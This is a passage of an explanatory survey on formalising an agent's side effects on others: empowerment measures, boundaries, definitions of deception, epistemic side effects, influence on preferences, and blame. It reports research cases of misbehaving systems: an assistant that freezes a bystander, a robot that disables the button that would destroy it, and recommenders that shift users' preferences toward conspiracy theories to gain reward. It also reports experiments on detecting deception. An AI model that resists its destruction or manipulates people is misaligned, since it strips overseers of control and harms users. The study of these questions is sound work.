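Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure the options of the agent that acts. A robot that can open a heavy door loses nothing by shutting it, even if the person inside can't open it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add other agents' prospects to the acting agent's reward. When it finishes in state $s'$, it receives

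$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward for the last step, each $V$ is a possible function giving the future reward others can expect from $s'$, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward against that of others.

One experiment uses a version of this formula for agents that act simultaneously. Two agents need the same key to make a box. With $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0$, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the second gains 90, so it returns the key once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. The scores are then −25 and −33. Once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, and the scores are reversed.

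A variant replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'),V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so that the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were. In another example, several agents will want to play with a doll after the first agent has finished with it. The first agent leaves the doll near most of them under the original formula, but leaves it where it was under the variant, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

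This approach needs estimates of what others want, on comparable scales, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to get them. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't need such estimates. It measures how much the resulting state can depend on a person's actions, and is defined as the greatest possible mutual information between the two. Someone with four moves that lead to four different squares has $\log_2 4=2$ bits of empowerment. If every move leads to the same square, she has 0.

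Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, use a related quantity to measure what an AI assistant does to a bystander. They take the mutual information between the actions she actually chooses and the state some steps later, and add it up over an episode, with later amounts discounted. If $J_B(\pi)$ is this total when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, the assistant disempowers the bystander when

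$$J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi)>0,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. This can detect losses that reachability misses. If an assistant will move you to any room but your own actions have no effect on which one, every room is still reachable, but your empowerment is 0.

Assistants were trained in random 5×5 gridworlds that contained a user, a bystander and movable boxes. Some assistants maximised the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 layouts.

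| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure arises because the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it removes by freezing her. Adding her empowerment to the assistant's objective helped her but reduced the user's reward. In 106 layouts where an assistant would otherwise have disempowered the bystander, this joint objective raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest.

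The meaning of these percentages depends on the reference policy, which is an assistant that acts at random and so sometimes moves boxes. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never frees her because this wouldn't help the user. That counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant might have freed her by accident. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained assistant has only failed to benefit her.

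In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) trained coding assistants to increase human empowerment. A simulated programmer's success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher with these assistants than with a baseline assistant trained with supervised fine-tuning.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prefer a measure based on the goals a person could attain. They treat any set of states as a possible goal. If $C_g$ is the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$, discounted for delay, her power in bits is

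$$I_h=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1.$$

They favour $\zeta=2$, which gives extra weight to reliable options. If we ignore delay, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth $\log_2 2=1$ bit, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes is worth $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2)=0$ bits.

They combine the power of different people as

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

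where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. With $\xi=2$, no increase in the power of three people who have 1 bit each can make up for reducing a fourth from 1 bit to 0. A further formula combines $P$ over time and across uncertain futures, so a robot that maximises the result has to consider people's power in the long run.

### When losing options is a harm

On the counterfactual account, losing an option harms someone only if she would have been better off with it. Cancelling a bus that she would never have taken does her no harm. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure, instead counts what a person is able to do as part of her well-being, so losing the bus can leave her worse off even if she would never have used it. Turner and colleagues make the more modest argument that options are worth preserving because nobody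 knows in advance which goals will turn out to matter, which makes a lost option a risk of harm rather than a harm in itself.

Having more options can leave someone worse off. Suppose a person is ten times as likely to choose the option she wants as any other particular option. With $\zeta=2$ and no delay, two options give her about 0.7 bits of power, nine about 1.5, and a hundred −0.25. A hundred options are therefore worse for her than a single certain one, which gives her 0 bits. Klyubin's measure assumes she makes no mistakes, so a robot that maximised it would offer her as many options as possible.

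Some options are also dangerous. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give a person the means to harm herself only if it predicts she almost certainly won't, because an injury would reduce her power later. This is a reason to withhold a dangerous drug from someone who is likely to misuse it. But the same reasoning can remove options that people should keep. In one of their models, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. In most versions of the model, the robot disables the second button because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives her. By their measure, this protects her power, although she has lost a way to get rid of the robot.

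All of these measures can miss an obvious injury. If someone twists your arm for a minute and does no lasting damage, you can still do everything you could do before, so undiscounted relative reachability is unchanged. Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on how many goals a person can attain and how reliably, but not on which goals they are. Someone who can choose among ten pleasant futures therefore has the same power as someone who can choose among ten miserable ones, $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits.

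Measuring empowerment can miss damage in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that saves the sushi by replacing it on the belt with a vase. The agent gains access to states that contain the sushi and loses access to those that contain the vase, so its empowerment may not change even though it has destroyed the vase.

Relative reachability would count the lost vase, but it doesn't measure how much the loss matters. In a model that records only whether a person is alive and whether a vase is intact, killing the person and breaking the vase each make half of the states unreachable, so both incur a penalty of 0.5. A more detailed model would give the death a larger penalty because a living person can be in many different states, but a large pile of bricks can too, so destroying it could also incur a large penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned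 from human feedback. With suitable weights, the measure could penalize a death more than a broken vase, but it would then depend on people's judgements about which states matter.

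## Changes to what other agents believe and want

People's judgements about which states matter are part of the world, so an action can change them, just as it can change what people believe. The states used so far list such facts directly ("Ann believes the bridge is safe"), but a physical description of the world doesn't. Even if it gave the position of every particle, someone would still have to work out where Ann is and what she believes and wants.

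### Finding agents in a physical world

*Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) addresses this problem in cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a set of cells, each with one of a few possible values, and a fixed rule that turns each pattern of values into the next. The model contains only structures, which are patterns on finite sets of cells, and doesn't label any of them as agents.

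Oesterheld asks how far a structure $s$ has the goal of maximising a utility function $u$, which scores entire histories of the world. He treats the goal as a hypothesis about the structure's origin, namely that somebody who wanted to maximise $u$ chose it. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$P(u\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

The prior $P(u)$ is higher for simpler utility functions $u$. $P(s\mid u)$ is higher if the structure $s$ is good at maximising $u$, and lower if many other structures are just as good. For example, entropy rises with or without most structures, so a structure that raises entropy probably doesn't have raising it as a goal.

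Suppose there are 100 possible structures and two candidate utility functions. One rewards keeping a certain cell lit and has a prior of 0.2. The other is constant, which represents not caring about anything, and has a prior of 0.8. Someone who doesn't care picks each structure with probability 0.01, while someone who wants the cell lit picks the best structure for the job with probability 0.5. The probability that this structure has the goal is

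$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.01\times 0.8}\approx 0.93.$$

If the other 99 structures share the remaining 0.5 equally, each of them has the goal with a probability of about 0.11.

A structure's welfare is the sum of $P(u\mid s)\,u(h)$ over all utility functions, where $h$ is the actual history. Total welfare is the sum of this over every structure at every time step. Oesterheld admits that nobody can compute this sum, that the priors are subjective, and that $P(s\mid u)$ depends on an unsettled theory of rational choice. He also worries that trivial structures with trivial preferences could dominate the total. In the example, nine of the poor structures together give the goal more weight than the best structure does. The sum also covers every finite set of cells, so it counts a person once as a whole and again without one of her cells.

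*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a different test, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues. An agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This test requires a causal model of the system, but no prior over goals.

### Crossing a boundary

A third approach is to locate an agent's boundary without considering its goals. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch divides the world into a living system's interior (its "viscera"), its boundary and its environment. The environment affects the system through the passive part of the boundary, which includes perceptions, and the system affects the environment through the active part, which includes actions.

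Critch calls a leak in this arrangement infiltration. It measures how much the environment's present state helps predict the next state of the interior and the active boundary, beyond what can be predicted from the system's own present state. If a toxin gets through a cell's membrane in half of all cases, and the cell's next state shows whether it did, the infiltration is one bit. Critch speculates that living systems tend to develop norms of respect for boundaries, because boundaries are easier to agree on than most preferences.

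Critch addresses the obvious difficulty, consent, with an example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but Critch sees no violation if Bailey opens up because of its own decision rule, a function that predicts a system's next interior state and actions from its own present state. A willing surgical patient is in the same position as Bailey, but an unconscious patient makes no decision for the surgeon to respect, so it is unclear whether operating on her would be a violation.

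Infiltration is harder to apply to ordinary influence. A lie, a warning and an advertisement all reach people through their eyes and ears, which belong to the passive boundary, so none of them involves any infiltration. Locking someone in a room takes away most of her options without crossing her boundary either. The measure also depends on uncertainty, so a blow that was certain to land adds nothing to it. If the environment does the same thing to someone in every possible history, its state carries no information about her.

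The boundary may be hard to locate. Critch's boundary is an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests searching the world's causal structure for the blankets of beings that matter morally. But Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that Markov blankets don't pick out a unique or fixed boundary in living things. Abram Demski has also objected to using Markov blankets for this purpose, according to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, though he no longer endorses a related post and other researchers disagreed with him.

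### Causing a false belief

To tell a lie from a warning, a definition has to refer to what the hearer believes. Ward and colleagues gave one in 2023 for causal models with several agents, and Sahbane and colleagues set it out as follows. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. A signaller $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a proposition if

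1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes the proposition, and it is false; and
3. $S$ does not believe it.

In their example, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. Only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 for doing what its type prefers, which is to defend if strong and to retreat if weak. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

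In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The target therefore does not attack a weak signaller, just as it would not if it had observed strength, but it would attack if it had observed weakness. It falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The weak signaller gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating honestly. The defence also passes the test for intention, because the weak signaller would rather retreat and get 3 if the target were never going to attack.

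The third condition only requires the signaller to lack the target's belief, not to believe the opposite. The signaller defends whatever its type, so by this definition it doesn't believe that it is weak either.

The verdict also depends on the baseline, which here is honest signalling. The target's expected payoff is 1 if the signaller is honest and 0.9 if it always defends. But a signaller that always defends reveals nothing about its type, so it leaves the target's belief the same as if there had been no signal. With no signal, the target would have relied on the 90% chance that the signaller was strong, spared it and got the same 0.9.

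According to *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), some philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, while others count letting a person continue with a false belief. *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out of its definition, under which a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that differs from the signaller's own and the receiver then acts in the signaller's favour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that definitions based only on behaviour may be useful for classifying risks but are too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. For example, a language model can repeat a common misconception because its training data favour it, without aiming to mislead anyone.

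A speaker who intends to create a false belief can also create a true one by mistake. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of Sartre's story *The Wall* in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*. Fascist interrogators ask Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, so he names the cemetery to mislead them. Ramon happens to be at the cemetery, and they kill him. Since the interrogators end up with a true belief, Pablo hasn't deceived them on Ward's definition. If he had honestly named the house, he would have given them a false belief and Ramon would have survived that search.

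Icard and colleagues apply several moral theories to the case. A Kantian rule of honesty forbids the lie, while a rule that allows lying to murderers and a theory based on expected outcomes both permit it. Under a theory based on actual outcomes, the lie was wrong, but Pablo's earlier lie that Ramon was in Madrid, which was false and protected Ramon, was right. Whether Pablo's statement was wrong therefore depends on more than the change in the interrogators' beliefs.

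Sahbane and colleagues also tested two ways of preventing deception. The first trains the signaller as if it had no influence on the target's decision, and the second checks each policy against the definition of deception and rejects deceptive ones. Both made the signaller honest in the attack game. In a second game, the signaller could gain only by telling the target about a hidden number. With the first method it learned nothing, because ruling out influence also rules out useful information. With the second it learned to report the number honestly, but the check goes through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

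### Side effects on what people know

Most changes to people's beliefs are unintended, so they are not deception. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change to agents' knowledge or beliefs that the actor's objective doesn't explicitly specify. Knowledge has to be true, so it can change while beliefs stay the same. If someone eats the cake you left in the fridge, you still believe it is there but no longer know it.

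They extend the reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, which includes other agents' prospects, by making those prospects depend on what the human has observed. The value $V(s')$ of the final state becomes $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is the human's history of observations. The value depends on both because her observations determine what she will do and the state determines how the world will respond.

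Klassen and colleagues compared three robots in a simulated kitchen. One ignored the human, one considered her interests but assumed that she could see everything, and one took account of what she had seen. The table shows how much each robot hindered her.

| Situation | Ignores her | Assumes she sees everything | Considers what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs dishes that the robot has used | 7 | 0 | 0 |
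| She needs utensils that the robot has used | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes but looks in only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor, and the robot's shortest path knocks it over | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard shows her food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The third robot gave up 4 points of its own reward to put everything back where she expected it. It did so partly because the experimenters made her reward count about four times as much as its own. They also wrote her possible policies by hand, so the robot didn't have to work out what she might believe.

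In the last row, the robot would have harmed her by giving her the true belief that there was food in the cupboard. In a similar example from Klassen and colleagues, Bob's assistant truthfully tells him that the mall is open, and he catches an infection there. A rule against causing false beliefs wouldn't cover these cases, while a rule against changing beliefs at all would leave people with outdated ones whenever the world changed.

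Their reward penalises the harm that false beliefs do to the human, but not the false beliefs themselves. Suppose a robot falsely tells a woman that her grandmother painted a picture she owns. She would enjoy the picture just as much without the story, and nothing she does depends on who painted it. The reward would not penalise the robot for telling her this. On Ward's definition, she doesn't even believe the story, because she wouldn't act differently if she learned the truth.

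Whether the lie harms her depends on what her utility function measures. If it measures only how her life feels, there is no harm on the counterfactual account. If it gives a weight of 0.1 to being right about her family, the lie does a harm of 0.1. Oesterheld's utility functions score whole histories, so hers could give a lower score to a history in which her neighbour deceives her, even if she never finds out. On the view that harm is whatever a person disvalues, she is like the vegan who unknowingly eats animal products. The false belief may also harm her later, for instance if it leads her to turn down an offer for the picture, so the lie can have an expected harm above zero even if only experience counts. This leaves open whether he wrongs her without harming her.

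### When an act changes the standard

An act may also change the preferences by which we judge its result. Suppose the old state is worth 8 and the new state 2 under someone's old preferences, but 3 and 9 under her new ones. Li and Lorini's logic excludes such cases by assuming stable preferences, but anyone using another method has to choose which preferences to apply.

| Standard | With the act | Without it | Verdict |
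|---|---|---|---|
| Her old preferences | 2 | 8 | loss of 6 |
| Her new preferences | 9 | 3 | gain of 6 |
| Whichever preferences she ends up with | 9 | 8 | gain of 1 |
| Both sets added together | 11 | 11 | no difference |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases with a variable $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an AI system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The system influences her if her reward functions develop differently than they would have under a baseline where it does nothing, so good teaching counts as influence too.

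In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would score seeing them at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. If we judge each round by Bob's preferences at the time, three rounds give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than the 0 he gets if the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise long-term engagement come close to using this standard.

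The test for intention from the attack game helps distinguish manipulation from accidental influence. If Bob were going to become a conspiracy theorist anyway, the system would do better to skip the first round and avoid the −100, so it shows him the first theory in order to change him.

Planning further ahead favors this kind of influence. In the example above, judging each period by current preferences gives 2 for the first period and 9 for each later one, compared with 8 in every period if nothing changes. Influence therefore gives the higher total over more than seven periods. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change, that a system that plans far enough ahead will always choose influence if it raises the long-run average reward. Oesterheld's total can have the same effect, because it counts a person at each time step as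 a separate structure with its own utility function. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, since clickbait is rewarded immediately and users lose trust only later.

Judging by earlier preferences seems to remove the incentive to change people, but it has two faults. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has an incentive to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. The system may also influence people in ways they come to regret. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every period at −10.

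Using the preferences that a person would have developed without the system avoids some of this lock-in. But the system then gets no credit for improving on that development, and it would still push Derek into poetry, since he would have kept his ambition without it.

A shared standard accepts an act only if every set of preferences agrees. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

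$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is expected utility by the reward function for $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. This rejects the act in the table, because her old preferences favour the old state. It would also reject the opposite act, which takes someone with the new preferences and the new state back to the old ones, because the new preferences score the old state 3 and the new state 9. The rule always favours whichever state inaction leads to. In the conspiracy case it permits nothing but inaction. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and conclude that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

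Adding up the scores treats a person's earlier and later selves like different people. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) applies this approach to saving, with one self for each period, and shows how easily the selves conflict. Suppose the first self gives consumption in three successive years weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The third self would agree only if she valued what she consumed two years ago more than what she consumes now. If she is indifferent to the past instead, she may wish she had saved more, even though she agrees with her earlier self about how much to save today.

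### Preferences that people should not have had to form

Later preferences are especially suspect when people have learned to want only what they can get. Philosophers call these preferences adaptive, and Jon Elster illustrates them with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the act in the table took away someone's chance of an education and she then stopped wanting one, her new score of 9 would be poor evidence that the act benefited her. Earlier preferences don't always help, because someone who grew up without the opportunity may never have wanted it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how power relations shape people's preferences about work, care, risk and obedience.

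The usual remedy is to judge by idealised preferences, such as those a person would have if she were informed and free from pressure. Carroll and colleagues' version uses $R_{\theta^*}$ throughout, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal cognitive state. Someone then has to choose $\theta^*$, and the person may never be able to reach it. Even if $\theta^*$ is chosen well, a system that uses it can move her away from that state, as Derek's ambition moved him away from his original one. If his original state is the ideal one, then by this standard the best life for him is one he will hate.

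The standard could also depend on why the preferences changed. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) suggests using the earlier preferences if the person gave in to temptation, and the later ones if her circumstances changed through illness or parenthood. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a similar distinction for revised moral judgements. If someone was still working out what she thought, her later answers reflect better-formed preferences, but other changes may deserve no weight. Both proposals require knowing what caused the change, and there may be more than one cause. If someone has a child and also gives in to temptation, the first paper's two rules conflict.

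The numbers alone don't contain this information. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence on Bob seem desirable. If the system showed him opera instead, he might again dislike the first evening and love the rest, and few people would object. A definition that used only the scores would have to treat the two cases alike.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of a person's preferences instead of picking those she has at one time. They want that course to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and empowering. They also review evidence that people rarely have ready-made preferences. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate, and choosing an option can make them like it more, mostly when their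 initial preferences were weak. If preferences often form only when people are asked, a person may have had no definite score of 2 or 8 beforehand.

These criteria separate some of the cases. Even with his new preferences, Derek doesn't endorse the life he was pushed into. Bob may well endorse having become a conspiracy theorist, so the objection to changing him has to rest on the manipulation or on the false beliefs behind his new preferences. The opera lover holds no such beliefs. A system could still have manipulated him in the intention test's sense, by showing him the first opera only because he would enjoy the later ones, but a friend who takes him to the opera may have the same plan.

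## When one agent is responsible for a change

The opera case shows that a judgement about an act can depend on what the agent was trying to do as well as on what changed. Judgements of responsibility and blame can also depend on both. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which draws on three psychological models of such judgements, points out that someone can cause an outcome without being responsible for it, and be responsible without being to blame. A train driver who hits a car crossing the line illegally causes a death but isn't morally responsible for it. Someone who lets a stranger drown because he would have died in the rescue may be responsible for the death in some sense, but few people would blame him.

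Writers define responsibility and blame differently. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern say an agent is responsible to the extent that his act was decisive, whatever he knew, and that his beliefs matter only for blame. The philosopher Sander Beckers says an agent is responsible only if he had certain beliefs. In his account, blame also depends on how bad the outcome was and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to avoid it. The train driver is therefore responsible but not to blame under Chockler and Halpern's definitions, and not responsible under Beckers's.

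### How close an act was to being decisive

If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, each voter seems less responsible for the result than if the vote had been 6–5. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture this with a degree of responsibility. If an act is not a cause of an outcome, its degree is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act in the but-for sense.

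In the 6–5 vote, any one of Mr B's voters could have reversed the result alone, so $k=0$ and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so $k=5$ and each has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, the degree is 1/501. For the fire, lightning and the arsonist's match each have degree 1 in the wet forest and 1/2 in the dry one.

These numbers rely on an older version of the definition of actual cause, which lets us give other variables values they didn't in fact have. On the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, a single vote in the 11–0 election is only part of a cause, as is each of two simultaneous fatal shots.

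The formula counts changed variables, so the result depends on what the modeller treats as one variable. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014), one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, and both support Mr B. If blocks can't be split, the voter with 3 votes makes no difference to the outcome, and his degree of responsibility is 0. If they can be split, his degree is 1/2, because he would be decisive if the other voter split his block 4–4. It would still be 1/2 if the blocks contained 1,000 votes and 1 vote.

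Halpern admits that the definition is naive and considers alternatives. The degree of responsibility could fall faster, as $1/2^k$, or the modeller could give each variable a weight. It could also depend on how many changes would make the act decisive. The larger voter could change his vote in eight ways, three of which would make the smaller voter decisive, so the smaller voter would have degree 3/8.

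### What the agent should have expected

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, we list the situations the agent considered possible before he acted, work out how responsible the act would make him in each, and average the results, weighting each by the probability he gave that situation.

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has a live bullet, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each of the ten thought his shot had a 10% chance of killing the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

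The degree of blame can be too low if we calculate it from the agent's own probabilities. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if we calculate it from the beliefs he should have had. The definition works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to decide which set is appropriate.

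Legal theories have also used the agent's beliefs after the event to assess blame. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with Joe, who sprays insecticide on his cornfield. This raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold would cost Glenn $300. Before anyone knows whether Glenn will fall ill, his expected loss from the spraying is 0.1 × $300 = $30. Once he has a cold, the probability that he would have caught it anyway is 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100. The two figures are consistent, because if Joe pays $100 whenever Glenn catches a cold, he pays 0.3 × $100 = $30 on average.

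These definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions. Chockler and Halpern say that Truman was without question partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether the bombing was morally reprehensible, we would also have to consider what else he could have done.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. They start from how much more likely an act $a$ makes the outcome $\varphi$ than an alternative $a'$ would:

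$$\delta=\max\{0,\;P(\varphi\mid a)-P(\varphi\mid a')\}.$$

They then reduce this if the alternative would have been costly. Let $c$ be the expected cost of an act, such as effort, danger or distress, and let $N$ be a number larger than the cost of any available act. The blameworthiness of $a$ for $\varphi$ relative to $a'$ is

$$\delta\times\frac{N-\max\{0,\;c(a')-c(a)\}}{N},$$

and the blameworthiness of $a$ for $\varphi$ is the largest value of this for any alternative.

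In their example, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life, and they would not find him particularly blameworthy for doing nothing. Suppose instead that Tom is drowning and will certainly die if Bob does nothing, which has a cost of 0. Bob could throw a rope, which has a cost of 10 and would save Tom with probability 0.6, or jump in, which would certainly save him but has a cost of 80 because it is so dangerous.

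| What Bob could have done | δ | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 100 | Blameworthiness if N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rope | 0.6 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.594 |
| Jump in | 1 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

Bob's blameworthiness is 0.54 for not throwing the rope when $N=100$, and 0.92 for not risking his life when $N=1{,}000$. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that $N$ should depend on the situation and that the discount for cost is somewhat subjective. So the formula doesn't determine how much danger we can expect Bob to accept, which is what people would argue about in a real case.

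The alternative also has to be better for the outcome in question. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it would reduce the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2 but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for the first five deaths and, ignoring costs, 0.8 for the sixth.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. Bob could have shot Tom, so if all acts are costless, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom being alive is 1. Calling this praiseworthiness wouldn't help, since nobody deserves praise for not shooting people. To assess praiseworthiness, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an act only with a default action, usually doing nothing, and give praise only for outcomes the agent intended.

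### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If we ignore costs, the person at the lever has a blameworthiness of 1 for the one death if he pulls it and 1 for each of the five if he doesn't. Most people think pulling the lever is reasonable. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. People typically find pulling the lever less permissible in this case, although the same people live and die.

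The doctrine of double effect, a traditional rule, explains the difference. It permits an act with a bad effect if the good effects outweigh the bad one and the agent doesn't intend the bad one as either an end or a means. To apply it, we need a definition of intention. Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition says that you intend an outcome if you wouldn't have acted had your act made no difference to it.

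More exactly, suppose an agent does $a$. Take a set of outcome variables, fix them at the values that $a$ would give them, and suppose that he does something else. He intends to affect those variables if

1. some alternative then has at least as much expected utility for him as $a$; and
2. this is not true for any smaller set of variables within the set.

An agent who intends to affect a variable intends the value he likes best among those he thinks possible. So a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death.

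The definition considers sets of variables because people can have several goals at once. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. He gets a utility of 100 if Rufus dies and −200 if he goes to jail. If the risk of jail is 10%, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting it would give Louis 100, so he intends Rufus's death. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, not planting it would give him 0, so he would still plant it and doesn't intend her death. If each death is instead worth 50 to him, he would still plant the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were. The smallest set that meets the conditions then contains both deaths, so he intends both.

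In the trolley case, suppose each death has a utility of −1 for the person at the lever, and the act of pulling it has a utility of −0.1. His total utility is then −1.1 if he pulls the lever and −5 if he doesn't. The table shows what his utility would be if he didn't pull the lever but we set one feature to the value it would have had if he had pulled it.

| Version | Fixed feature | Value of not pulling | Does he intend it? |
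|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary side track | the five survive | 0 | yes |
| Ordinary side track | the man dies | −6 | no |
| Loop | the trolley hits the man | −1 | yes |
| Loop | the man dies | −6 | no |
| Loop, with one variable for collision and death | the man dies | −1 | yes |

On the ordinary track, the agent foresees the man's death as a side effect but doesn't intend it. On the loop, the agent intends the collision as a means, but whether he also intends the death depends on whether the model uses separate variables for the two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This dependence on the model is a problem for anyone who wants to base the doctrine of double effect on their definition, because an agent could often avoid the charge of intending a death by describing the events in more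 detail.

Which effects an agent intends also depends on which alternatives we consider. A man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and pleases his parents. If we compare his choice with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway.

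### Conditions for moral responsibility

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, ask when an agent is answerable for an outcome, in the sense of being a proper target of praise, blame, reward or punishment. They give three conditions:

1. *Agency*: his conduct resulted from an appropriately autonomous choice.
2. *Causal relevance*: his conduct was a causal factor for the outcome.
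3. *Opportunity to avoid*: he had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

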